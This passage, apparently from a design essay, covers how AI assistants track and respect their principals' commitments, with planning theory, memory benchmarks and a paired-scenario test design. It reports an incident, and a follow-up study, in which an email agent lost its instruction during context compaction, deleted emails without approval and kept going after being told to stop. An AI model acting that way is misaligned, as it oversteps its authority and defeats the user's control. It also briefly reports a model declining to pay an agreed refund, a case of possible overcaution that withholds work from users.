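Suppose the agent is heading for a 6-point hole three steps away that needs one tile, which lies one step from the hole. Its likely value is 6 / (3 + 2), or 1.2. Two new holes then appear. Hole A is worth 12 points but is four steps away and needs two tiles, which lie two and three steps from it, so its likely value is 12 / (4 + 4 + 6), or about 0.86. Hole B is worth 9 points, is one step away, and needs one tile, which lies one step from it, so its likely value is 3. The agent should ignore A and switch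 to B. But A is worth 6 points more than the current hole and B only 3 more, so any v low enough to make the agent consider B also makes it consider A.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a variant of Tileworld in which agents reconsidered at fixed intervals instead of using an override. A cautious agent deliberated again at every tick, an intermediate one after a set number of ticks, and a bold one only after completing its current intention. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they didn't waste time deliberating, but cautious agents did best when it changed very fast. Cariani thinks these findings hold up in more detailed models, although he expects rules that respond to what has changed to do better than reconsidering at fixed intervals.

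The philosopher Piotr Makowski also emphasises the planner's surroundings. In *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning* (2016), he argues that Bratman's account of stability gives them too small a role, and he proposes a further norm, "plasticity", which requires plans to be flexible in response to them. He thinks this norm matters most in unstable surroundings, where people often abandon intentions without reconsidering them.

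An agent can also estimate whether it is worth thinking again. Schut and Wooldridge's *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents* describes a method by Russell and Wefald in which an agent compares the expected value of deliberating with that of acting. Schut and colleagues built a Tileworld agent on this idea, using two numbers to approximate those values. One is the agent's distance to the intended hole. The other is its average distance from every square on the board, divided by the estimated number of holes that have appeared since it last deliberated. The agent reconsiders unless the second number is larger. If its hole is six steps away and the average distance is eight, it carries on after one new hole (8 against 6) and reconsiders after two (4 against 6). Cariani objects that this comparison ignores how many points the new holes are worth and whether any are close.

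These experiments leave out much of what matters to an assistant. The Tileworld agent works alone, so abandoning a hole inconveniences nobody. Deliberating also uses up the agent's own time, whereas an assistant mainly has to save its principal's attention. The findings about frequent reconsideration therefore apply mostly to how often an assistant should interrupt her.

### A cheap test for reconsidering

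Cariani proposes a more general override. He first considers comparing how desirable the new option and the current plan are overall, but rejects this because working out overall desirability is most of what deliberation does. His own rule uses "known determinants", which are factors that affect desirability and that the agent already knows, or can estimate, at almost no cost. An option triggers the override if, for at least one such factor i,

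dᵢ(new option) − dᵢ(current plan) > τᵢ

where dᵢ scores each option on that factor and τᵢ is the factor's own threshold.

In the Tileworld example, the agent could set thresholds of 7 for points and one step for closeness. Hole A then fails both tests, and B passes the closeness test because it is two steps closer than the current hole. The agent gets both cases right, which no single points threshold allowed. It can still make mistakes, since a 1-point hole right beside it would also pass the closeness test. Cariani gives reasons for his rule but no experiments, and says simulations should compare it with the alternatives.

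His rule compares a new option only with the current answer to the same question. Suppose someone has booked a weekend trip to New York to see a musical, and then one of their favourite artists announces a concert in the Washington area for the same weekend. Both answer the question of what to do that weekend, so the concert may trigger the override. An option stays excluded if the person's plans don't already answer the question it addresses.

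This restriction would exclude some bargains that a principal might want to know about. Her dinner in Edinburgh settles what she will do on Friday evening, but she hasn't settled how she will get there. The cheap late train is a possible answer to that second question, so the assistant has no current answer to compare it with and excludes it however cheap it is. If the question were "Where will she be at seven on Friday?", the dinner and the train would both be answers, and the assistant could compare them. The result therefore depends on how the designer frames the questions. An assistant can avoid this problem by relying on the second comparison described earlier, which includes the clashing options.

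### When to report a clashing option

Rosie notices the alternative, weighs it and changes the plan. An assistant working for a principal can notice a clashing option and report it, but only the principal can reconsider the commitment.

Let G be the net gain if she switches, which is the option's advantage over the best compatible one minus the trouble of changing her plans, including the trouble for other people. Let r be the probability that she would switch if she knew about the option, and a the cost to her of reading about it. The assistant should report the option when

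r × G > a

Suppose a separate message is a burden of 5 to her, as a question was in the earlier train example, and an extra line in a message she is already reading is a burden of 1.

| Clashing option | r | G | r × G | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late train that saves 60, with 20 of trouble to move the dinner | 0.1 | 40 | 4 | Adds a line when proposing the earlier train |
| Late train that saves 150, with the same trouble | 0.3 | 130 | 39 | Sends a message |
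| Meeting worth 100 during the school pickup, with 20 of trouble to find someone else to go | 0.01 | 80 | 0.8 | Doesn't mention it |

Here the commitment is certain, unlike in the earlier calculation about whether to act, exclude or ask. The assistant uses its estimates only to decide whether to tell her about the option, so a bad estimate can lead to an unnecessary message or a missed bargain, but not to a broken promise.

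The threshold needs adjusting as plans progress. Makowski lists a "snowball effect" among Bratman's reasons for sticking with a plan. Acting on a plan brings its goal closer and often makes it more sensible to continue, and abandoning it can become socially harder. On Monday, moving the dinner might cause 20 of trouble. By Friday afternoon the sister has hired a babysitter and started cooking, so the trouble is 80, and the chance that the principal would switch has fallen to 0.05. Telling the principal about the train that saves 150 is then worth only 0.05 × 70, or 3.5, which no longer justifies a message.

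People make some commitments to avoid the very options that the rule would report. If a principal has asked her assistant to stop her ordering sweets on impulse, a message about half-price fondant is the temptation she wanted to avoid, and a high r makes it stronger. For such commitments, the assistant should report only a change that affects the principal's reasons for the commitment. Bratman and colleagues introduced the override for unanticipated events, and a sale is not one, because she already knew that sweets are sometimes cheap.

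The assistant should always report a threat to a commitment. If engineering works close the line on Friday afternoon, she may miss the dinner without choosing to, so the assistant should tell her at once, even if it has no better option to offer.

Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might eventually adjust the threshold of its own override, raising it after too much fruitless deliberation and lowering it after too many missed opportunities. An assistant can tell when to raise the threshold by counting how often the principal ignores its reports. Knowing when to lower it is harder, because if the assistant doesn't show her an option, neither of them learns whether she would have taken it. The assistant could occasionally report an option that falls just below the threshold and see what she does.

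### Telling the principal what was left out

An assistant that follows this rule will exclude most clashing options without telling the principal. She usually wants this, but it hides the assistant's mistakes, such as not knowing that the dinner has moved to Saturday, and prevents her from judging whether a commitment is still worth keeping.

The assistant can disclose exclusions briefly by grouping them by the commitment they conflict with. Suppose its principal has a dinner on Friday, and 15 of the 40 trains it finds arrive too late. Below its recommendations, it could write "15 trains hidden because they arrive after your dinner on Friday. The cheapest would save £60." She can ignore the line, open the list, or say that the dinner has moved. The £60 is how much more she would pay for the cheapest train that gets her to the dinner, though the dinner may be worth more or less than that to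 her.

The assistant has to be careful about which commitment it names. Suppose the cheapest train clashes with the dinner and also leaves before her last meeting at work ends. Moving the dinner wouldn't make that train possible, so the assistant should mention both commitments for that train. When it tells her how much she could save by moving the dinner, it should count only trains that clash with the dinner alone.

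How much an assistant should tell its principal about an excluded option depends on how it learned of the commitment. If the commitment is a dinner in her calendar, one line is enough. If the assistant inferred from four train journeys that she doesn't fly, it should tell her about that inference the first time it hides a flight, because she may just have had no reason to fly. Once she confirms the policy, it can stop mentioning each flight and include hidden flights in an occasional summary, such as a monthly list of the commitments that excluded the most options.

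Disclosure also makes it harder for an assistant to misuse the filter. A company that sells both the assistant and the train tickets might want some trains left off the list. If the assistant names the commitment behind every exclusion, the principal can at least check that the commitment is hers.

### When nothing fits

Sometimes every option clashes with something. The café owner has a school pickup at 16:00 today, and a client can meet her only at 15:00. The school is 75 minutes away by bus or 50 by taxi, so an hour-long meeting would make her late either way.

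The assistant should first look for changes to details that she hasn't settled, such as holding the meeting by phone. It can compare these changes by their cost in context, since even an expensive one can keep every commitment. If none works, it should tell her which commitments can't all be kept and what each way of resolving the conflict would involve. She could decline the meeting or ask her son's father to go to the school. The second is possible only if she has settled that someone will collect the boy, rather than that she will do it herself, so the assistant should present it as a question. A search over changes to the whole set of goals, like the one in the example of the two conferences, can help draw up this list of options, provided that the principal makes the choice.

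### When a new request displaces an earlier plan

A principal can also cause the clash herself. Suppose she has promised to help her brother move house on 13 May, then tells her assistant to register her for a conference in Lisbon from 12 to 14 May. She has authority over both plans, so she may have changed her mind about the move, but she may just have forgotten the date.

*Reasoning about Multiple Plans in Dynamic Multi-agent Domains* gives the rule that a planner should not drop a task it has committed to performing unless it first retracts the commitment. The assistant therefore must not treat registering her for Lisbon as cancelling her commitment to help with the move. Only she can retract that commitment. If she says "Lisbon instead of helping with the move", she has retracted it, and the assistant can go ahead. Otherwise it should ask whether she still plans to help her brother.

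The same paper argues that a planner needs to distinguish plans it intends to carry out from hypothetical ones. While the assistant waits for her answer, it can hold Lisbon as a hypothetical plan, finding flights and checking when registration closes without spending anything. It can even hold two hypothetical plans that clash, since neither excludes other options yet.

If the earlier commitment is a general policy, the new request may be only an exception to it. A woman who has given up flying and asks for a flight to a funeral probably hasn't abandoned the policy. The assistant can book the flight if she clearly asked for one, and keep excluding flights from later trips until she says otherwise.

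Cariani separates when to reconsider an intention from how to revise other plans if that intention changes. The person who chooses the Washington concert over the musical also has to cancel a hotel and sell tickets. An assistant can list such consequences before the principal decides. Among the consequences of choosing Lisbon, her brother would have to find another helper and would lose the van she had offered to drive. If she still chooses Lisbon, she can tell him herself or ask the assistant to do it.

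### Choosing between events for the principal

Some assistants go further and choose between clashing events on the principal's behalf. In *PEARL*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, CalConflictBench, to test how well language models do this. They interviewed people in research labs and technology companies and used real calendars and organisation charts to write priority rules for roles such as chief executive or PhD student. A program then generated a year of regular meetings for each simulated user and added overlapping events.

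In each round, the agent sees a set of overlapping events and must accept one and decline the rest. It can see the organisation chart, the calendar and the user's past decisions, but must infer the priority rules. The main test used ten users, each with 104 decisions and five events per decision, and gave the agent the last 20 rounds as history. Guessing at random would be wrong 80% of the time.

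| Model | Wrong choices over 104 rounds | Change in errors from first quarter to last |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35% | 9% fewer |
| Qwen3-30B-Think | 35% | 16% fewer |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38% | 9% fewer |
| GPT-5-nano | 41% | 12% fewer |
| Qwen3-4B | 45% | 3% more |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 65% | 3% more |

The models learned little from a year of feedback. Showing Qwen3-8B more past decisions didn't reliably help either, and it made more errors as more events overlapped. All these models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, which may do better.

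Li and colleagues propose a method called PEARL to improve on this. It gives the model a memory, called the Strategy Hub, that holds a fixed number of written strategies about the user, such as which attendees or topics take priority. In each round, the model can read or update these strategies before it decides. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for giving a valid answer, making the right choice, ranking the right event near the top, and using the memory. The reward for using the memory starts high and shrinks over the year, while the reward for ranking grows, so the model first learns to collect evidence about the user and then to apply it.

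With Qwen3-4B as the base model, PEARL cut the error rate from 45% to 12%. Giving the same model the memory without training lowered it only to 41%, and ordinary supervised training lowered it to 27%. PEARL's errors fell by 76% between the first and last quarters of the year, so it adapted to each user. But the same program generated the training and test calendars, and the simulated users follow fixed rules for their roles. Li and colleagues note that real people also decline meetings because they are tired or stressed, and they don't present the system as ready for use.

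An error rate of 12% still means about 12 wrong choices per user over the 104 decisions, compared with 36 for GPT-5. How much each error matters depends on what the agent declined, but the benchmark counts wrongly declining an optional seminar the same as wrongly declining a meeting the user promised to attend. The agent also can't ask the user about a conflict or leave it for them to settle.

A model like PEARL is therefore better suited to predicting a principal's choices than to making them. If she has answered none of five overlapping invitations, the assistant can use the predicted ranking to suggest one. If she has already accepted one of the five, the filter keeps that one, and the assistant can use the ranking to help estimate r, the chance that she would want to hear about another.

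## Keeping the record of commitments current

A principal's commitments can change after her assistant records them. The café owner's promise to the roaster ends on 31 December, and her son may move to a school that finishes at 15:30. If the assistant misses the first change, its filter will block suppliers she is free to use. If it misses the second, it will accept meetings that make her late for the pickup.

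### When a commitment ends

In *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990), the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned Bratman's theory into a formal logic. On their account, a committed agent keeps a goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal, that it never can, or that its reason for adopting the goal no longer holds. An assistant has to add a fourth case, because the principal can also change her mind, and she doesn't owe the assistant a reason.

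| How it ends | Example | Who can tell | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | She has had dinner with her sister | The assistant, from its records | Removes the entry |
| Impossible | Her sister is ill and has called the dinner off | The assistant, if the news is reliable | Removes the entry and tells her |
| Reason gone | She capped her spending to repay a loan, and has repaid it | Only she can | Keeps the cap and asks |
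| Change of mind | "I've started flying again" | Only she can | Removes the entry at once |

The assistant should ask about the loan because it may know only one of her reasons for the cap. She might have found that she likes having money left at the end of the month.

Breaking a commitment is weak evidence of a change of mind. If a principal with a monthly spending cap overspends in March, she may have given up the cap, or she may have had a bad month and intend to keep to it in April. Even if she has changed her mind, that alone doesn't end a promise she made to someone else.

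### Beliefs that depend on plans

The end of one commitment can affect others. Shoham's proposal for separate databases of beliefs and intentions led to a series of logics describing how, beginning with one by Thomas Icard, Eric Pacuit and Shoham in 2010. van Zee, Dastani and colleagues (2015), in *Consistency Conditions for Beliefs and Intentions*, give Shoham's conditions in plain form:

1. The planner's beliefs are consistent with each other.
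2. The planner intends at most one action at any moment.
3. If the planner intends an action, it believes that the action's effects will come about.
4. If the planner intends an action, it does not believe that the conditions the action needs are absent.

The fourth condition is weaker than the third. A traveller can plan to fly before checking that his passport is valid, as long as he doesn't believe it has expired.

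The third condition causes a difficulty known as the "Little Nell" problem. A robot intends to rescue Nell from a railway track, so it believes that she will be safe. It then sees no need for a rescue and drops the intention. An assistant could make the same mistake with the rent. It plans a payment for the first of the month, concludes that the rent will be paid, and deletes the payment as unnecessary.

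The solution is to separate two kinds of belief. In the terms of van Zee and Doder (2016), in *AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions from a Database Perspective*, strong beliefs hold whatever the planner intends, and weak beliefs are what follows once its intentions are added. Van Zee and colleagues define the second kind as

weak beliefs = Cl(B ∪ {post(a)ₜ : (a, t) ∈ I})

where B is the set of strong beliefs, I the set of intentions, post(a)ₜ the effects of doing action a at time t, and Cl adds everything that follows logically. "The rent will be paid" is then a weak belief that depends on the planned payment, so it can't be a reason to delete that payment.

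Suppose a man in Lisbon plans to take a 14:00 flight to London on Friday and meet a former colleague there for dinner at 20:00. His assistant has strong beliefs that the flight will run and that the restaurant will be open, and a weak belief that he will be in London on Friday evening. The airline then cancels the flight. The assistant's strong belief about the flight changes, the man has to drop his intention to take it, and the weak belief loses its support. He can keep the dinner plan if a 16:00 flight would still get him there in time, though he now has to decide how to travel. If no flight would, he has to drop the dinner plan too, and someone should tell the colleague.

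A new intention, by contrast, changes only the weak beliefs. If the man decides to visit a museum in London on Saturday, the assistant can add the weak belief that he will be there that day. The strong beliefs stay the same because his decision doesn't make any flight run.

An assistant that stores both kinds of belief as plain facts will still have the note "in London on Friday" after the cancellation, and may book him a London taxi because of it. If each weak belief is linked to the intention behind it, the assistant can remove the belief along with the intention.

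The conditions must also hold for all the intentions at once. In van Zee and Doder's main example, an agent intends to attend a workshop and then a conference, but its budget covers only one of them. Under the 2010 logic, the two intentions were coherent because the agent could afford each trip separately. Van Zee and Doder require that the second action still be possible after the first.

*AGM* in the title refers to a standard theory of how to revise beliefs, named after the three people who proposed it. Van Zee and Doder prove that any revision obeying their rules can be described by a ranking of the ways the world might be and a "selection function" that picks which intentions to keep. Their rules restore coherence but don't determine which trip to give up. An assistant can remove the cancelled flight on its own, because nobody can take it. When several sets of intentions would be coherent,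 the principal should choose among them.

### Losing an instruction when the context is shortened

An assistant can also lose track of a commitment that is still in force. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so many agents replace the earlier part of a long session with a summary, a step developers call compaction.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and not to act until she told it to. According to her account, reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, the agent had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real one was large enough to trigger compaction. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," she wrote. The agent began deleting emails and carried on after she told it to stop. Yue was not certain of her explanation. According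 to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and wondered whether she had missed one.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested her explanation with an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b. They gave it a similar request, compacted the session into a summary once it passed 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and then prompted it to continue without authorising any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30. It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction, and in 28 of the 75 where the summary dropped it.

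Restating the instruction after compaction reduced the number from 30 to 13. In at least one session, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them, which may be why a reminder wasn't always enough.

Wang and colleagues then inserted standing instructions into 150 long contexts drawn from chats, tool use and research tasks. The summaries kept 17% of them on average. They did somewhat better on 126 constraints that people had written in real software requests, but no summarization method kept more than 28.6%. A separate program that extracted the constraints, stored them apart from the summary and added them back after each compaction kept over 90% in the three controlled settings. Models then followed the constraints on 93% to 96% of test questions.

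This is a good reason to store commitments outside the conversation, and it makes sorting them correctly more important. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) grades stored knowledge by how much loss is acceptable in compression. Constraints must be kept intact, while an agent may merge preferences and discard past events. Under that scheme, an assistant that files "I don't fly" as a preference for trains may later lose the constraint when summarising.

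### Holding the right fact and not using it

An agent can have access to a commitment and still fail to act on it. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, measured how often this happens in simulated customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. A user establishes a fact in one session, such as the place, day and time of a dinner, and a later session requires a tool call that depends on it. In the hardest tasks, the user has changed the fact in the meantime.

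One kind of memory searched past sessions for relevant passages. In 55 of the hardest tasks it returned the latest value, but the agent, running on gpt-4.1-mini, acted on that value in only 30, an "ignore rate" of 0.45. An earlier run with a cruder search had a rate of 0.53. Both rates are probably a little high, because a manual check of 100 cases found seven scoring errors, and in all seven the agent had used the value but the automatic scoring missed it.

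Mishra and Mishra found in the records that when old and new values appeared side by side with no dates or sources, the agent sometimes averaged them, asked, or picked the old one. They also found that when a task needed several facts, the agent used those closest to the wording of the request. This is a particular problem for commitments, since a request for a train shares few words with a note about dinner.

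*Mem2ActBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can turn earlier conversations into tool calls. Its 400 requests, built from 2,029 sessions, leave out details the user gave earlier, as in "book that flight". The details the agent fills in are scored with F1, which falls when the agent omits a correct value or adds a wrong one. Agents scored 10.0 out of 100 without memory, 30.7 with the best search method, and 53.8 when given exactly the right memories. Better search would therefore help considerably, but even perfect search would leave many errors. The tests used Qwen2.5 models from 2024, so newer models may do better.

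The largest errors in Mem2ActBench came from details that the user had never specified. The models often invented a plausible value instead of leaving the tool's default in place. An assistant that does this with a partial plan makes it look as if the principal has settled something she left open. If it saves the result, it may later exclude options because of its own guess.

Well-timed reminders can help an agent complete its tasks. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a second agent that kept a list of requirements and findings and, at intervals, either sent the working agent a short reminder or stayed silent. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the working agent, success rose from 37.6% to 45.9% on command-line tasks and from 55.0% to 61.8% on customer-service tasks. The stronger Claude Opus 4.6 gained about 2.5 percentage points on each. Choosing when to intervene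 worked better than showing the whole list or sending a reminder every time. The natural moment for an assistant to mention the dinner is just before it pays for the train.

### Old facts that stay in memory

Mishra and Mishra also compared kinds of memory on facts that had changed. The figures below show how often the agent completed the task.

| Memory | Customer support | IT operations | Personal assistance |
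|---|---|---|---|
| Searches past sessions for relevant passages | 70% | 35% | 45% |
| Rewrites a summary after each session | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Overwrites entries in a structured store | 95% | 75% | 100% |

Combining the structured store with the search did worse than the store alone, because the search brought back old values. Claude Sonnet 5, tested only on customer support, showed the same pattern, scoring 75% with the search and 100% with the other two. A record of commitments should therefore hold one current version of each entry. The old versions are worth keeping in case an update was a mistake, but in a log that the planning model doesn't see.

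Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 75% of the customer-support tasks, even with complete transcripts. It quoted the updated refund correctly but declined to pay it, because the only evidence that anyone had agreed to the amount was its own earlier messages repeating what the user had said. This may be sensible caution. If each entry in the record included its source, an assistant could distinguish an amount someone had authorised from one a customer had only claimed.

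Ordinary accuracy scores can hide a reliance on old facts. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, simulated weeks to months of conversations with ten fictional people whose preferences, activities and goals kept changing. Their score subtracts a penalty for using outdated memories:

score = max(0, M − λ(1 − F))

M is the share of required current facts that an answer includes, F is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out, and λ is the share of checks that concern outdated facts. Suppose an answer should include three current facts and leave out one outdated fact. If it includes all four, M is 1, F is 0 and λ is ¼, so the score is 0.75, whereas a test of recall alone would give it full marks.

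The penalty lowered the average score across six memory systems by about 12% after a week of conversations and 29% after three months. Of 25 bad recommendations sampled, 16 came from failing to forget outdated information. One person had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the agent suggested a historical biography. All six systems used GPT-4o-mini to write their answers, which will have lowered the scores, but the growth of the penalty over time is more worrying for an assistant that someone keeps for years.

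People often don't say when something has changed. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a new remark makes an earlier one out of date without contradicting it. For example, a user who cycles to work every day mentions months later that he has broken his leg. The assistant should stop planning his commute by bike, even though he didn't mention his commute then. The best system tested, in a group that included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered only 55.2% of the questions correctly. Models often accepted an outdated assumption when the question contained it, as in "Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?"

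If a principal who has committed to cycling to work breaks his leg, the commitment is on hold but hasn't ended. The assistant should record that and ask him about it again in a couple of months. If it deleted the entry, it would have no record of the commitment when he recovered, and if it ignored the injury, it would keep ruling out a parking space while he can't cycle.

### Memories that conflict with no single answer

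Overwriting works when the newest statement is the right one. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, August 2026) collects 541 cases where nothing in memory determines the right answer. In some, a preference depends on something the request doesn't mention, such as whether a message is urgent. In others, the person keeps starting and abandoning a routine. In the rest, sources disagree, as when a written insurance policy requires one way of filing a claim and someone has verbally allowed another.

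Two judge models scored answers from 0 to 20 on noticing the conflict, explaining it, matching confidence to the evidence, asking useful questions and staying faithful to the memories. Even when given every relevant memory, the best of five models scored below 15. All five were weakest at asking useful questions. They also did badly with routines that came and went. They recounted the history accurately but then recommended a fixed plan as if it would last.

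Simple rules didn't resolve the conflicts either. "Newest wins" treats the latest phase of an on-and-off routine as permanent. "Most frequent wins" produced a tie in 28% of the cases that depended on the situation. Yang and colleagues got better results by having the model choose a type of response (commit, give a conditional answer, ask, verify, wait, or try something reversible) before writing it, although the gains varied between models.

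A principal who has stopped and restarted running four times may have a policy she finds hard to keep, or may just run when she feels like it. Her record of runs fits both, so the assistant should ask her whether her lunch hour is reserved for running, rather than assume the answer from whether she currently runs.

### A procedure for keeping the record

An assistant can prevent many of these failures by storing a few more details with each commitment and checking them at set times.

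1. **Source.** Keep her own words and where they came from, and mark anything the assistant inferred.
2. **Date.** Record when she made the commitment and when she last confirmed it.
3. **Scope.** Record what the commitment covers, and whether it is active or on hold.
4. **Expiry.** A one-off plan ends with its occasion. A policy gets a review date, when the assistant asks whether it still holds. A promise stays until she has kept it or the other person has released her.
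5. **Who may cancel.** She can drop her own plans, and her sister can call off the dinner. An email from a stranger saying that the dinner is off changes nothing.
6. **Dependents.** List the bookings and weak beliefs that rest on the commitment, so that the assistant can revisit them when it ends.
7. **Recheck before costly steps.** Before paying, sending or deleting, reopen the calendar entry or message behind each relevant commitment instead of relying on a stored copy.

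The assistant can usually recheck an entry by itself, and needs to ask the principal only when the source is her own word. Suppose that a policy has a 2% chance of lapsing in any week without her mentioning it. The chance that it has lapsed is about 8% after four weeks and about 18% after ten. Suppose also, as in the train example, that she loses 60 if an option is wrongly excluded and 5 if she is asked a question. Asking becomes worthwhile from the fifth week, when the chance reaches 9.6% and the expected loss from not asking is 5.8. Once she answers, the count of weeks starts again. The 2% is invented, but an assistant could estimate the real rate from how often she corrects its entries.

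### Holding people to who they were

When an assistant filters options by past commitments, it gives a person's earlier self power over her present self. Suppose someone tells her assistant at 25 that she will never work for an oil company. At 40, she might consider a job running an oil firm's offshore wind farms, but the assistant leaves it off her list, so she never hears of it.

Bratman's defence of stability doesn't fully answer this objection. His planner does her own filtering, so she runs into the things she has ruled out and can notice that she no longer minds them. When an assistant does the filtering, she loses those encounters. The assistant also doesn't forget, whereas people's resolutions often fade as their lives change. Sometimes the fading is a failure that the person would want help with, and sometimes she has outgrown the resolution, but an assistant that enforces every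 old entry treats both as failures.

The best reply is that commitments can expire and be easy to cancel. If the resolution about oil companies comes up for review every year, the choice she made at 25 never binds her for more than a year without her agreement. If she can end it at any time with one sentence and no explanation, it binds her less than most promises to a friend. The reviews needn't be a burden, since reviewing 20 policies in one yearly message comes to 24 on the earlier figures for batched questions. The assistant also has to tell her which commitments are hiding options, because she can't cancel one she has forgotten.

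The reply is weaker for commitments that someone makes to guard against her own later wishes. A person who has given up gambling may want that commitment to be hard to cancel at eleven at night. She could decide in advance that a cancellation takes effect only the next morning. Her earlier decision would then override her later wish, but only for one night and on terms she chose. The assistant shouldn't impose such a delay on its own initiative.

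The reply doesn't cover promises, but being held to her word for someone else's sake is part of what she agreed to.

The objection applies most strongly to inferred commitments, because the principal never chose them. If an assistant concludes from years of declined invitations that her Fridays are taken, it holds her to her past behaviour, though she may since have divorced, left her religion or become more sociable. The results from Chao and colleagues suggest that assistants often miss such changes when nobody announces them, so these entries need an expiry date that applies even if the assistant notices nothing. A few months seems long enough, after which the assistant should ask her or let the entry lapse.

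## Testing whether an assistant respects commitments

An assistant that never books a train that conflicts with its principal's dinner plans may be respecting those commitments, or it may just avoid evening trains. A test that counts only missed dinners would give it a perfect score in either case. A designer can distinguish the two by using pairs of scenarios that are identical except for one commitment.

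### A test built from pairs

Suppose the principal asks for the cheapest train to Edinburgh on Friday, and it arrives at 8.40 in the evening. In the clashing version, her inbox contains an email in which she accepts her sister's invitation to dinner at seven. In the harmless version, the same email turns the invitation down. The assistant should avoid the train in the first version and book it in the second, which gives two measures:

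leak rate = clashing versions where it books the train / all clashing versions

clog rate = harmless versions where it refuses or avoids the train / all harmless versions

The planted commitment has to be clear enough to score. *InferPriv* (2026), which tests assistants for privacy leaks, requires that a user's constraint have direct support in the user's stored memories, rule out some plans, and allow an objective check of whether a plan satisfies it. Dinner at seven on Friday meets all three criteria, but "I should see more of my sister" rules out no particular plan. Requiring direct support excludes commitments that an assistant has to infer, for example from years of declined invitations, so a designer who follows this criterion strictly will test only the easier cases.

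A test should let the assistant find the commitment by looking for it, without otherwise giving it away. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) gave each fictional user an inbox of ten emails that hinted at personal traits. Emails for opposite levels of a trait differed only in their bodies, not their subject lines, so an agent had to open them to learn about the trait. In a control condition, the agent could see the inbox but not open any email. The same control can be used to test commitments. If an assistant avoids the 8.40 train just as often when it can't read the emails, it isn't responding to the dinner.

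A third version of each scenario, which states the commitment without giving the answer, can show why an assistant leaks. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) uses this kind of version to test everyday reasoning. In its 100 pairs, one edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, removes an unstated constraint, and another version states the constraint ("the couch is far too heavy to carry"). In the train scenario, the principal could mention the dinner in her request. If the leak rate then falls from 30% to 5%, the assistant's main problem is finding commitments. If it falls only to 25%, the main problem is that the assistant books over the dinner even when told about it. Both problems occur. In *P-ContextBench* (2026), where the relevant facts are scattered across several apps, models could often recover fixed personal facts but had trouble turning a person's constraints into the right decision before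 acting.

Designers should also run each scenario several times, because one run of each can't show whether the assistant fails at random or only on certain kinds of commitment. A leak rate of 30% could mean that the assistant has a 30% chance of booking over any given dinner, in which case it would book over at least one of four Friday dinners with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. It could also mean that the assistant always respects dinners and always overlooks some other kind of commitment.

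The test should count questions separately from leaks. An assistant that asks about the dinner in the clashing version hasn't leaked, but one that asks in every harmless version wastes its principal's attention. The designer can record how often the assistant asks needlessly, or limit its questions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives the agent a notice stating how many optional questions it may ask in a conversation. Steps that the agent's policy requires, such as confirming a consequential action, don't count toward the limit. Under such a limit, an assistant can't get a perfect score by asking every time.

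### What the two rates mean in use

An assistant that lets through 30% of the options that clash with a commitment (its leak rate) and blocks 20% of harmless ones (its clog rate) would score 75% on a test with equal numbers of each. But most requests have nothing to do with any commitment. If only 50 of 1,000 requests touch one, the assistant breaches 15 commitments, correctly blocks 35 options and needlessly blocks 190 harmless ones. Fewer than one in six of its blocks is right, so its principal may well stop paying attention to them.

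The table compares it with two assistants that use no judgement. The losses are those from the earlier train example, 400 for a breach and 60 for wrongly excluding an option.

| Assistant | Breaches | Needless blocks | Requests handled correctly | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks 30%, clogs 20% | 15 | 190 | 79.5% | 17,400 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 950 | 5% | 57,000 |
| Ignores commitments | 50 | 0 | 95% | 20,000 |

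The assistant that refuses everything breaches no commitments, and the one that ignores commitments handles the most requests correctly, so neither the number of breaches nor the number of correct responses is a good measure alone. The first assistant is only slightly better than ignoring commitments, and it would be worse if fewer than about 41 requests in 1,000 touched a commitment. At 50 in 1,000, cutting the clog rate by one percentage point saves 570, while cutting the leak rate by one point saves 200. If blocked options are easy to replace, cutting the leak rate saves more, as with the strict and lax filters earlier.

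Small errors in the clog rate, the share of harmless options the assistant needlessly blocks, also matter a lot. With 100 harmless scenarios, a measured rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the assistant might needlessly block from 115 to 265 options per 1,000 requests. Designers should therefore write several harmless versions of each scenario that clashes with a commitment. They also need a realistic figure for how many requests touch a commitment, because the 50 per 1,000 used here is an assumption. A developer could estimate it by checking a sample of real requests against the principals' calendars and messages, with their permission.

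### Checking that people would expect it

A pair is a fair test only if people agree on what the assistant should do in each version. The raters for *The Model Says Walk* chose the action that fitted the constraint in 96.5% of ratings when the constraint was present and in 9.8% when it was absent. Their leak rate was therefore 3.5% and their clog rate 9.8%, so a clog rate of zero is probably the wrong target. Selectivity is the difference between the two percentages, which equals 1 − leak rate − clog rate and is 0.867 for these raters. The assistant with rates of 30% and 20% scores 0.5, and the two that use no judgement both score 0.

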